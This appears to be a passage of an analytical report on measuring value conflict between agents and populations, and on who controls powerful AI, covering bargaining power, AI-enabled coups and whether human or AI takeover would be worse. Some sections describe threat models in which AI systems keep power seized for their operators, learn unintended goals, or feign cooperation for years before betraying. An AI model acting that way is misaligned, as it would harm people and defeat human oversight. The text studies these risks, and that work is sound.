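The most important limitation is that what agents do can differ from what they want. Suppose A and B are both selfish, and a court fines each defector 3 units. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector brings −2 instead of 1, so both players cooperate. B scores 1 on Kosoy's measure every time they play. But their payoffs before the fine, which represent what they want, still have a correlation of −0.69. As long as the court can enforce the fine, A can rely on B's conduct and has little reason to care about B's motives. If B becomes powerful enough to ignore the court, it will defect, and A could not have predicted this from B's perfect record.

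## Measuring agreement across a population

Two-agent measures compare one pair at a time, but a town of 10,000 people has about 50 million pairs. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, instead ask how likely two random agents are to have incompatible goals. They adapted the idea from a model of public controversy, which estimates how often two members of a population would take opposing sides on a topic.

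### The chance that two goals conflict

Their score treats each "problem area", such as housing or road safety, separately. Each agent has at most one goal per area. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c, which runs from 0 for fully compatible goals to 1 for goals that rule each other out. In a large population where a share pᵢ has goal i,

misalignment = 2 × Σ pᵢ·pⱼ·cᵢⱼ,

where the sum includes each pair of different goals once. The 2 is there because either person could be the one drawn first.

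Suppose a town has one empty plot, where 60% of residents want a park, 30% want a car park and 10% want a playground. The plot can't hold both a park and a car park, but a playground might fit beside either.

| Goals of the two people | Chance of drawing them | Conflict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, car park | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Park, playground | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Car park, playground | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

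The score is 0.45. In the other 46% of draws, both people want the same thing and add nothing to it.

To combine several areas, Kierans and colleagues multiply each pair's conflict in each area by √(m₁·m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are how much the area matters to each agent, from 0 to 1. They then average over the areas. Two people can therefore be allies on one issue and opponents on another, and a conflict adds nothing to the average if one of them doesn't care about the issue.

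The score measures how common conflict is, not how bad it is. A large population split into two completely opposed halves scores 0.5, and one split into ten equal, opposed factions scores 0.9, but the first may be much closer to civil war.

### Simulations and two case studies

Kierans and colleagues tested the score on populations of artificial agents. With three mutually exclusive goals assigned at random, the score settled near two thirds as the population grew, regardless of the number of problem areas. It rose when there were more goals, was highest when equal numbers of agents held each goal, and fell as one goal became dominant. These results follow from the formula, so they show that the score behaves as intended, not how much people disagree.

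The first case study involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's AI recommender system. The customer wants cheap, convenient groceries and wants to avoid buying household goods on impulse. The retailer wants to make a profit and clear its stock, and the recommender tries to maximise the value of each purchase. The average conflict score among the three is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. The worst conflict, between the customer and the recommender over household goods, scores 0.70 after weighting, but two milder conflicts lower the average for household goods.

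Now suppose the shop has 1,000 such customers. Nearly every random pair then consists of two customers with the same goal, so the household score drops from 0.42 to 0.002, although each customer faces the same recommender as before. The formula counts every agent equally, and Kierans and colleagues list power among the things their model leaves out. A population can therefore score close to zero while one powerful agent is in conflict with everyone else.

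The second case study considers a mixed population of self-driving cars and pedestrians across eight areas, including collisions, red lights and speed. The scores were low even when the researchers assumed complete conflict in every area, because most of the areas mattered little to pedestrians. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, their figures give about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians but 0.11 overall, and the collision score probably matters more to a pedestrian in danger of being hit.

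None of the conflict values came from data. The researchers chose them for the shop, assumed them for the road, and either set them or drew them at random in the simulations. They took the cars' priorities from the penalties in a driving-simulator challenge and estimated the pedestrians' priorities themselves. To apply the score to a real population, we would need to know what people want and which of their goals conflict. Surveys provide some evidence about what people want.

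### Differences within and between groups

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts human values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In one of his questionnaires, respondents read 21 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich, and rate how much each person is like them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring the scores, which means measuring each answer against the respondent's own average. Centred scores can show that Anna values power more than tradition, but not whether she cares more about power than Ben does in any absolute sense, for the same reason that two people's utilities have no common scale.

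Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much these priorities depend on where people live. They used three sets of data:

- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries;
- representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries;
- representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries, from the World Values Survey.

Research comparing values across countries has found more consensus than disagreement. People in the countries studied gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, competence and relationships with others. Only conformity showed the pattern expected if each country had its own shared set of values.

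The World Values Survey, a network of social scientists, has run nationally representative surveys in almost 100 countries since 1981. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, used answers to the survey from 86,272 people in 60 countries to compare groups on 22 measures, including Schwartz's values, trust and moral attitudes. For each pair of groups, they estimated how much the distributions of answers overlap. If two groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists call a medium difference, the distributions still overlap by 80%.

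The average overlap was 93%. It was about 97% between women and men, 96% between age groups, income groups and levels of education, 90% between religious denominations and 84% between countries. On the morality of matters such as abortion and homosexuality, however, the overlap between two countries was as low as 6%. The typical respondent in Pakistan rated how justifiable such things are at 1.14 out of 10, and the typical respondent in Sweden at 7.14.

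The topics a survey covers strongly affect how much agreement it finds. Saucier (2014) found moderate differences between countries on topics that cross-cultural studies rarely include, such as materialism and Machiavellianism, and suggested that psychologists should study a wider range.

We can use the overlaps to estimate how much of the variation lies between countries. Hanel and colleagues report that the mean answers of two countries differ by 0.39 standard deviations on average. If the countries' means follow a normal distribution, about 11% of the variation in people's answers is between countries and the rest is within them.

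Two countries' answers can overlap completely even when the people in them often disagree. If half the people in each country wanted to ban alcohol and the other half wanted to keep it legal, the countries would overlap by 100%, but two random people would disagree half the time. If answers within a country are normally distributed, two random compatriots differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while two people from countries whose averages are 0.39 apart differ by 1.17. A foreigner's values are therefore only slightly further from yours, on average, than a compatriot's, mainly because your compatriots already vary so much.

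### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online game created by researchers at MIT, asked players whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The results, published in 2018, covered about 40 million decisions by players from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia. The players were volunteers who came to the website, so they don't represent their countries as well as the respondents in the World Values Survey do.

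They were also judging accidents that happened to other people. A father who thinks a car should kill its one passenger to save five pedestrians may still want his daughter to travel in a car that protects its passengers. If other parents agree with him on both points, none of them would want their own child in the car they all recommend.

### What people want from AI systems

Surveys about religion or power don't directly measure how people want an AI system to behave. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose what to talk about, and the researchers encouraged them to bring up their values and subjects people disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer.

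Most participants agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 out of 100 in importance on average, with a standard deviation of 26. People also preferred different answers to nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

Participants also differed in which models they preferred. One model dropped seven places in the ranking when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Americans would prefer their most frequently chosen model over three others picked at random only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement probably had little to do with values, since participants gave lower ratings to answers with many line breaks and to refusals.

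Kirk and colleagues then let small groups choose a model for everyone. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to choose one that the population rated poorly. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative group of 100, the population as a whole tended to do better, but non-white participants did worse.

A larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), compared the range of people's preferences with the range of models' answers. It surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as a request for help with a wedding toast. Three of the answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama, a model made by Meta.

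Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions on which countries differ in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The second runs from concern with physical and economic security to self-expression. People within each country varied a great deal on both dimensions, but the five countries looked much alike. Countries that differ on questions about God or abortion may hardly differ on requests for travel tips.

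Twenty-one models answered the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model scores for both secular and self-expression values. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The 41% figure probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. Zhang and colleagues left out default answers, which people chose 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. An American who answered about 14 questions on the two dimensions would have only five or six choices left to determine both scores. With so few choices, even people who chose at random would appear to have a wide range of values. The models' scores averaged many more answers, which makes the models look more alike. The default answers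 were also so popular that it is hard to argue they ignore most people's preferences.

There is better evidence that the models' answers were too similar. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, so the models could express other values but seldom did unless asked. Tests on Infinity-Chat, a 2025 dataset that Zhang and colleagues cite, also showed that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. All these results concern models that companies have since replaced.

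Similar answers can also conceal disagreement between people. Suppose two grieving users ask for comfort, and one wants a religious reply while the other wants a secular one. If all four options are secular, a company that learns from their choices won't discover the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that four common ways of adapting models to people's preferences mostly failed with ordinary sets of answers. With deliberately varied sets, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value more than the original model did in about 70–90% of comparisons.

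Community Alignment is a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, built using varied sets of responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same request instead of inferring it from different conversations.

### Shared answers and compatible goals

A survey would count Bob and Sally as a perfect match if both rated family as very important. But that shared value would also make them compete for a school place or a house.

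The score that Kierans and colleagues devised has the same problem, because it assumes that two people with the same goal never conflict. This is true of an agent-neutral goal, such as saving a rare bird, but not of an agent-relative one. If 1,000 families want the same house, the score is 0 when we record each family's goal as "my family gets the house". For these same families, the score is 1 when we record the goals as "Bob's family gets the house", "Sally's family gets the house" and so on, because every pair then conflicts.

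In the case study of cars and pedestrians, both sides have the goal of avoiding a collision, which by the usual rule would mean no conflict. The researchers assumed some conflict anyway, since each side may want to avoid the collision in a different way. That was sensible, but it shows that somebody has to look beyond the wording of a goal to see whether it brings people into conflict.

People can also agree on a value but mean different things by it. Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, studied the concrete examples people associate with abstract values. One person who values security might want stricter policing while another wants better unemployment benefits, and they could compete for the same budget.

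Disagreement can be just as misleading. A Catholic and an atheist may give opposite answers to every question about God and still live next door without trouble. The two grieving users could each get the reply they prefer, because neither is harmed by what the other reads. The lack of a model that most Americans preferred is therefore a serious problem only if everyone has to use the same one. Separate models would not resolve a disagreement over whether abortion should be legal, because each side wants a law that also applies to the other.

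### Ordinary cases and extreme outcomes

Surveys cover situations that people can easily imagine. This makes the answers more reliable, but a powerful optimiser may choose outcomes that no respondent has considered. A survey could accurately measure how far two agents' values agree on familiar options without detecting extremal Goodhart, in which that agreement fails to hold on unfamiliar options.

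Rating scales also have a maximum, so two people might both give power the highest rating even though one wants to chair the parish council and the other wants to rule the country. The difference hardly matters while neither can get more than a seat on the council.

Groups that overlap heavily can also have very different proportions of extreme members. If two countries' averages are 0.39 standard deviations apart and their answers are normally distributed, they overlap by about 84%. But people who score more than three standard deviations above the lower country's average are over three times as common in the higher-scoring country. If the people who most want power are also the most likely to get it, these few people matter more than the overlap between the countries.

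### Asking about compatibility

It would be better to ask Sally, "If Bob could arrange things exactly as he liked, would you be better or worse off than without him?" Her answer would measure harm directly, without a common scale for her utilities and Bob's. Bob would answer the same question about Sally, and his answer could differ from hers. For a whole population, we could calculate how often one random person's favourite outcome would harm another random person. If we already knew who would be powerful, we would ask everyone else about that person alone, which avoids the mistake of counting the shop's recommender as one agent among a thousand.

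The question would also have to specify what Bob could do. In the division model, a family that gave 999 others a combined weight of 0.01 harmed them unless it could make the stock about a hundred times larger, but its answers to a values survey would be the same whether or not it could do so.

For everyday conflicts, a survey could name the scarce thing and ask what people would accept instead. The questions about moral universalism come close, since they make people divide money between two recipients, but the respondent's own family isn't usually competing with a stranger's. Bob and Sally's survey could describe one house that suits both families and ask how much money each family would need to be equally happy with the smaller house next door. If Bob would need £5,000 and Sally £20,000, Sally could take the larger house and pay Bob £10,000, and both would be better off than with the smaller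 house and no payment. If each would need more than the other could pay, their goals really conflict. The amounts depend on wealth and on how much each family wants the house, so a low figure from a poor family doesn't show that it cares less.

These questions work for houses because Bob and Sally can picture both options. Few people have thought about what they would do with the resources of a whole country, and fewer could describe the resulting country well enough for a stranger to say whether they would want to live there.

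## What happens when one group directs a powerful AI system

Suppose Bob owned an AI system that could bring about whatever outcome he liked best. Sally would want to know whether the system did what Bob wanted, and what Bob wanted for her. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) separate these concerns into direct and social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that controls it. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

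### Direct and social alignment

In one example, Ted builds an algorithm to screen job applications. He doesn't want it to discriminate by race, so he removes race from the training data. The algorithm still discriminates, because it infers race from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the algorithm does something Ted didn't want.

In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people using it. He learns that the system is making politics much more polarised, but leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so only social alignment has failed. If the polarisation had dismayed him, the same system would have failed at direct alignment too. How far direct alignment protects other people therefore depends on how much the operator cares about them.

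Korinek and Balwit describe the difference in terms of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them. A perfectly altruistic operator would count these effects in full, so the two kinds of alignment would coincide. A less altruistic operator counts only part of them. If utility is linear in money, an operator that gives a stranger's welfare a tenth of the weight of its own would run a system that earned it £1,000 and cost the stranger £9,000.

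Even a perfectly altruistic operator might misjudge what society wants, or not notice when that changes, and so become in effect a dictator.

A socially aligned AI system can still harm some people. When one company's system improves and takes customers from a rival, the rival loses money, but most societies permit this because competition benefits consumers. Korinek and Balwit would count that system as socially aligned. They also think a system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if some people lose their jobs.

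How to weigh such gains and losses depends on the social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for society as a whole. If the function adds up what each family has, every division of 440 units between Family A and Family B ranks equally, but if it counts only what the worse-off family has, 220 each ranks highest.

There may be no complete ranking to follow. In the eighteenth century Condorcet noticed that a majority can prefer X to Y, another majority Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options avoids all such problems unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect the choices that nearly everyone agrees on. They expect larger groups to agree on less, though they think almost everybody would want to avoid human extinction. This standard would rule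 out the worst uses of Bob's system, but it wouldn't settle ordinary conflicts, such as whose child should get the last school place.

### Which humans?

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller similarly asked about AI systems that serve groups, because he thought alignment researchers usually imagined either a single user or all of humanity. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, who want different things from it. An AI system that advises an army platoon might learn its goals from the lieutenant and sergeants who use it. Their careers and appetite for risk differ from those of the ordinary soldiers, and nearby civilians cannot teach the system anything.

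Some people replied that the question was premature. One compared it to arguing about a rocket's destination before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Miller answered that the destination matters a great deal if most people would be delighted to see it land on their enemies.

Another reply was that alignment only has to rule out horrible results. A citizen can live with a government that doesn't share all her values, as long as it won't decide to kill her. This minimum is sensible and close to what Korinek and Balwit propose, but somebody still has to make a powerful operator accept it.

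Society can impose rules on the operators of powerful AI systems and rely on them to control their systems, or it can impose rules on the systems directly. The second approach helps when operators would rather break the rules, or when they mean well but lack the skill to follow them. It can also make enforcement easier. When individual loan officers decided who could borrow, it was hard to prove that they were biased, but a regulator can test an algorithm for bias.

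New abilities can also create a need for new rules. Watching people used to take so much labour that governments reserved it for important suspects, which protected everyone else's privacy. When AI greatly reduced the labour required, that protection disappeared, although no law had changed.

### Would more people be a threat too?

Matthew Barnett argues that if adding powerful agents with different values made his life worse, ordinary population growth would too, because each new person has their own values and reduces his share of the world's power. Yet he doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. He also wouldn't worry about a world of 80 billion agents of roughly human ability, 90% of them AI systems, unless they were warlike, cut off from human culture or inclined to band together against people.

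His reason is that a larger population leads to more invention, specialisation and trade. When a population grows tenfold, the average person's share of everything falls by 90%, but that person still has more if total output grows more than tenfold.

Steven Byrnes replies that ordinary life is very different from sole control of the universe. Alice and Bob might each be horrified by what the other would do with every galaxy, but still benefit from being neighbours. Almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care about each other to some extent. Byrnes thinks that roughly 1% of people deal with others in a purely calculating way, and that they already do a lot of damage. He would be very worried if the population grew only by adding such people.

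Barnett thinks that selfish people would mostly behave well because they want others to trade with them, risk punishment if they commit fraud, and benefit from laws that stop others from defrauding them. These reasons explain well why a selfish baker sells bread instead of stealing from his customers, but each depends on other people being able to stop trading with him or punish him. They would not restrain someone who needed nothing from anyone and had no punishment to fear, so Barnett's argument has little bearing on sole control.

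Another objection is that slower growth might eventually produce the same wealth while leaving today's people with a larger share of it. Barnett answers that he would be dead by then. That is a strong reply for someone who wants a long and comfortable life, but a weaker one for someone who cares about how distant galaxies are eventually used, since that person can wait and would lose a lot by having a smaller share.

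People may not need to control an AI system to get what they want from it. For example, people who want tasty food only for themselves could all support a system that feeds everyone. Each needs the system only to take their own hunger into account, and would gain nothing more by controlling it.

Sharing a powerful AI system can work because people's appetites are limited. If ten people want three meals each and the system can make 100, everyone can eat without anyone getting less. If it can make only 20, each person would rather control the system than share it. Even when there is plenty, someone who could build the system alone would feed the others only if he cared about them a little or needed something from them.

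### What the power to refuse is worth

We can use Family A and Family B again to compare the value of being cared about with the value of being needed. Suppose A had 60 units and B had 40, and new technology raises the total to 440. If A controls the whole stock, with logarithmic utility and a concern weight of 0.1, it leaves B with 40 units and keeps all 340 new ones. B is no worse off than before, but its shortfall is 400.

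Now suppose that the technology works only if both families cooperate. A standard prediction of what they would agree is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It maximises the product of the two families' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If both are selfish and value every unit equally, they choose a and b to maximise

(a − 60)(b − 40), where a + b = 440.

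The product of the two families' gains is largest when the gains are equal, so each family gets 170 of the new units. A ends up with 230 and B with 210. The result doesn't depend much on the shape of the utility function, since logarithmic utility gives about 238 and 202. A would need a concern weight of 0.91 to leave B with 210 units out of concern alone.

Being needed is therefore worth far more to B than A's modest concern, but its value depends on what A could do without B's agreement:

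| Without an agreement | A would have | B would have | Bargain (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock doesn't grow, and each family keeps what it had | 60 | 40 | 230, 210 |
| A takes B's 40 units, but can't make the stock grow | 100 | 0 | 270, 170 |
| A makes the stock grow alone, but can't take B's 40 units | 400 | 40 | 400, 40 |
| A makes the stock grow alone and seizes everything | 440 | 0 | 440, 0 |

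B is better off when A needs its work, even if A can seize its property, than when the law protects that property but A has no need for B's work. If AI systems could do people's jobs, those workers would lose most of their bargaining power even if the courts still protected their property. Korinek and Balwit suggest that nearly everyone would oppose building an AI that replaced all human labour unless people had another way to support themselves. In the table, such a system would leave B with the 40 units it already had, while a family that had owned nothing would still have nothing.

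When A can also seize everything, a selfish A has no reason to offer B anything. Trade and law protect B only while B, or someone acting for B, can refuse to cooperate with A. Once neither can refuse, B has to rely on A's concern for B, which would leave B 40 units at a weight of 0.1 but only about 4 at 0.01.

A may not be certain that it can seize the stock. Suppose the winner of a fight takes all 440 units and the loser gets nothing, and that A is selfish and values every unit equally. A would then prefer fighting to a bargain worth 230 units if its chance of winning were above 52%. If A's chance were 90%, B could expect only 44 units from a fight, and could bargain for more only if fighting would destroy some of the stock. B therefore has reason to worry about a new weapon even if A never uses it, because the weapon could reduce what B can bargain for.

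Farm animals can't bargain or vote, so their treatment already depends entirely on people's concern for them. Barnett observes that many people dislike causing animals to suffer but eat meat anyway. He expects people to use obedient AI systems much as they use money now. The typical American household spends about 3% of its budget on gifts and charity, and most of the rest on itself. If people used AI the same way, those with something to trade could do very well, while everyone else would depend on the small share that others gave away.

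### How a few people could seize power

Law protects B only if enough people are willing to enforce it against A. Someone who wants to overthrow a government usually needs soldiers, officials and engineers to help, and any of them may refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each of whom is 95% likely to obey, and a single refusal would expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 would obey is about 0.6%. If copies of one AI system did all 100 jobs, they would probably all make the same choice, so the chance could be as high as 95%.

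These figures exaggerate the difference, because people are influenced by what others do and don't decide independently. But they help explain the concern behind *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. The group wouldn't need popular support, or even a loyal army, if AI systems could do the necessary work.

The same uniformity could make a coup harder. If a developer trained its system to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, every copy would refuse. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this would be a rule for the system instead of its operators, and it could stop a customer or a general from using the system in a coup. It would be less effective against the people who train the system, since they could change the rule or secretly exempt themselves. Protection against them has to come from someone they don't control, such as a court,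 an outside inspector or a rival with a comparable system.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup by people using AI could turn into a takeover by the AI. People who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI systems to carry out the seizure, and could not easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems had goals of their own, this would be an excellent opportunity to keep the power for themselves. The commenter concludes that attempted coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over, rather than futures in which an AI does. But the commenter grants that if AI systems took over a country and then handed it to the person who had told them to do it, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

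### Whether a human ruler would be better than an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) questions whether a human dictator would be better than an AI one, as most people would probably assume. He describes the essay as a rough note and isn't confident in its conclusions.

Davidson first compares a typical AI system with a typical person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. AI developers can monitor their systems much more closely and reward them for being honest and kind. He thought the AI systems of early 2025 already met human moral standards better than most people do.

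Neither a typical person nor a typical AI system would seize power, so we need to compare the ones that would. Suppose we score agents' values, with higher scores being better by human standards. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, because we know less about what they will value. If only agents that score below −1 seize power, the people who do so average −1.5 and the AI systems average −2.1, so the AI systems that take over are worse even though AI systems are better on average.

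Davidson makes this argument with a graph but finds it too simple, because whether an agent seizes power depends less on its ultimate goals than on how willing it is to obey the law, cooperate and accept correction. Training might fail to make an AI system accept correction but still give it fairly good goals.

Suppose that willingness to seize power is a separate trait with a correlation of only 0.3 with bad values, and that the most willing 16% of each group seize it. Those people would average −0.5 and those AI systems about 0.1, so the AI systems would now be better. The order reverses again if the correlation is above about 0.66. The comparison therefore depends on this correlation, which may differ between people and AI systems.

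Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed, manipulative or callous, and thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to be sadistic or vengeful. A human ruler might also make huge mistakes that a more capable AI would avoid, though the ruler could ask an AI for advice. However, people often behave badly to get ahead, and might become kinder once their position was secure.

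He also gives a reason to doubt this. Future AI systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity, and only a little on kindness. A system trained this way might care mainly about using resources well and finishing on time, and it could fill the future with activity that people would consider worthless.

Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* developed this objection. One pointed out that systems trained by trial and error often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, an image classifier meant to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers in the photographs. Another thought that Davidson was right only if alignment turned out to be easy, because when alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to take over and its values are likely to be worse if it does.

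The strongest objection is that hardly any competent person wants to kill everyone, whereas many possible AI goals would lead to human extinction as a side effect. One reply is that we have little evidence about what people would do with unlimited power, because nobody has had it. Hitler had practical reasons to keep some people alive and loyal, because he needed them to carry out his plans, but a dictator who could replace everyone with AI systems would not have those reasons.

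The critic answered that, beyond food and comfort, people mostly want others to love, admire or fear them. This seems right about most people, but it is not very comforting, because a ruler who enjoys being feared only needs to keep people alive. The defender of Davidson's view added that AI companions might eventually be funnier, braver and friendlier than humans, so even a ruler who wanted admiration might not need us.

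The critic's better argument was that extinction is permanent. People under a terrible ruler may one day get a better one. That gives human rule an advantage unless the ruler can use AI to make the regime last forever, or would inflict suffering so severe that the victims would rather be dead. Davidson's argument is a good reason not to assume that any human ruler would be safe, but a much weaker reason to prefer an AI.

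### Respecting boundaries for their own sake

So far, Family B's safety has depended on how much A cares about it and what A needs from it. *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) considers another possibility, that A might respect what belongs to B simply because it is B's. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip-making AI.

Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their spare money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in their gardens. Most people who believe in a liberal society would leave them alone, as they would stamp collectors or fans of noise music. Carlsmith calls wanting to stop them a "meddling preference", which is a preference about what other people do with things that are properly theirs.

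In theory, a powerful enough strict utilitarian would replace human bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently, much as a paperclip-maximising AI would replace them with paperclips. Carlsmith thinks most people's ethics aren't like this. He thinks that if you woke up as the most powerful being in a peaceful alien civilisation that made nothing but paperclips, you should probably let the aliens carry on. What they want would count as a reason in itself, even though you don't share their taste.

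Suppose next that the paperclip lovers work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and gradually become the most powerful group on Earth without breaking any law. Everyone else keeps their rights and has more room than anyone has today, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from a world in which the paperclip lovers kill everyone and take their property, and that preventing it would justify much less violence. In this report's terms, the peaceful version involves an enormous shortfall but little or no harm.

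In the division model, secure property protected B when A's concern for B was too weak to do so. Respect for boundaries would also protect B, and unlike a court, it would still work when nobody could stop A.

Respecting people's rights doesn't help B get a share of things that nobody owns yet, such as distant galaxies. It also doesn't guarantee a good future. Carlsmith accepts that a world could respect everyone's rights and still contain no love, joy or beauty, if the people who cared about these things had too little power to keep them going.

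Boundaries are also hard to define. One commenter on the essay, who has come to reject liberalism, points out that a new block of flats can take away its neighbours' sunlight, and that treating this as a violation makes it harder to build homes. Parents may tell their children what to eat and send them to school, but must not abuse them. Ordinary parenting and abuse both involve control over a child's life, so we tell them apart by how much harm they do, and people dispute that too. If a powerful AI enforced boundaries, everyone would have a reason to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary that somebody had crossed. Carlsmith claims only that people have a lot of experience of working out the rules, not that the rules are settled.

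Carlsmith would extend this tolerance to some AI systems. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the wishes of all humans, not just those of the programmers. Carlsmith argues that the reasons for including other people, such as fairness, also apply to AI systems that already share the world with us and whose interests matter morally. The AI theorist Wei Dai objects that we should wait, because we can hand over power later but may not be able to get it back. Carlsmith replies that the programmers could say the same about the rest of humanity. Dai responds that including all humans partly means not taking away power they already have, while Carlsmith is proposing to give AI systems more than they have.

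Byrnes, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, lists reasons why respect for boundaries might not last, though he doesn't take a firm position. An agent that cares only about results can keep its promises when that is useful and break them when it can get away with it, so it may outcompete agents with real scruples. New weapons may make attack much easier than defence. A human who wants allies has to be generous or charming, but an AI system could make more copies of itself. Few people can pretend to be cooperative for years while waiting for a chance to betray their friends, but AI systems might be much more patient.

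Cooperation between powerful AI systems might then require proof of what each one values. Carl Shulman suggests that two of them could openly build a third, design it to carry out their agreement, and take turns handing over small amounts of resources to it. If one stopped, the other would have lost very little. This arrangement could protect agents that have something to hand over. Someone in Family B's position, with nothing the others need and no way to resist them, could benefit only if one of the others insisted on including that person.
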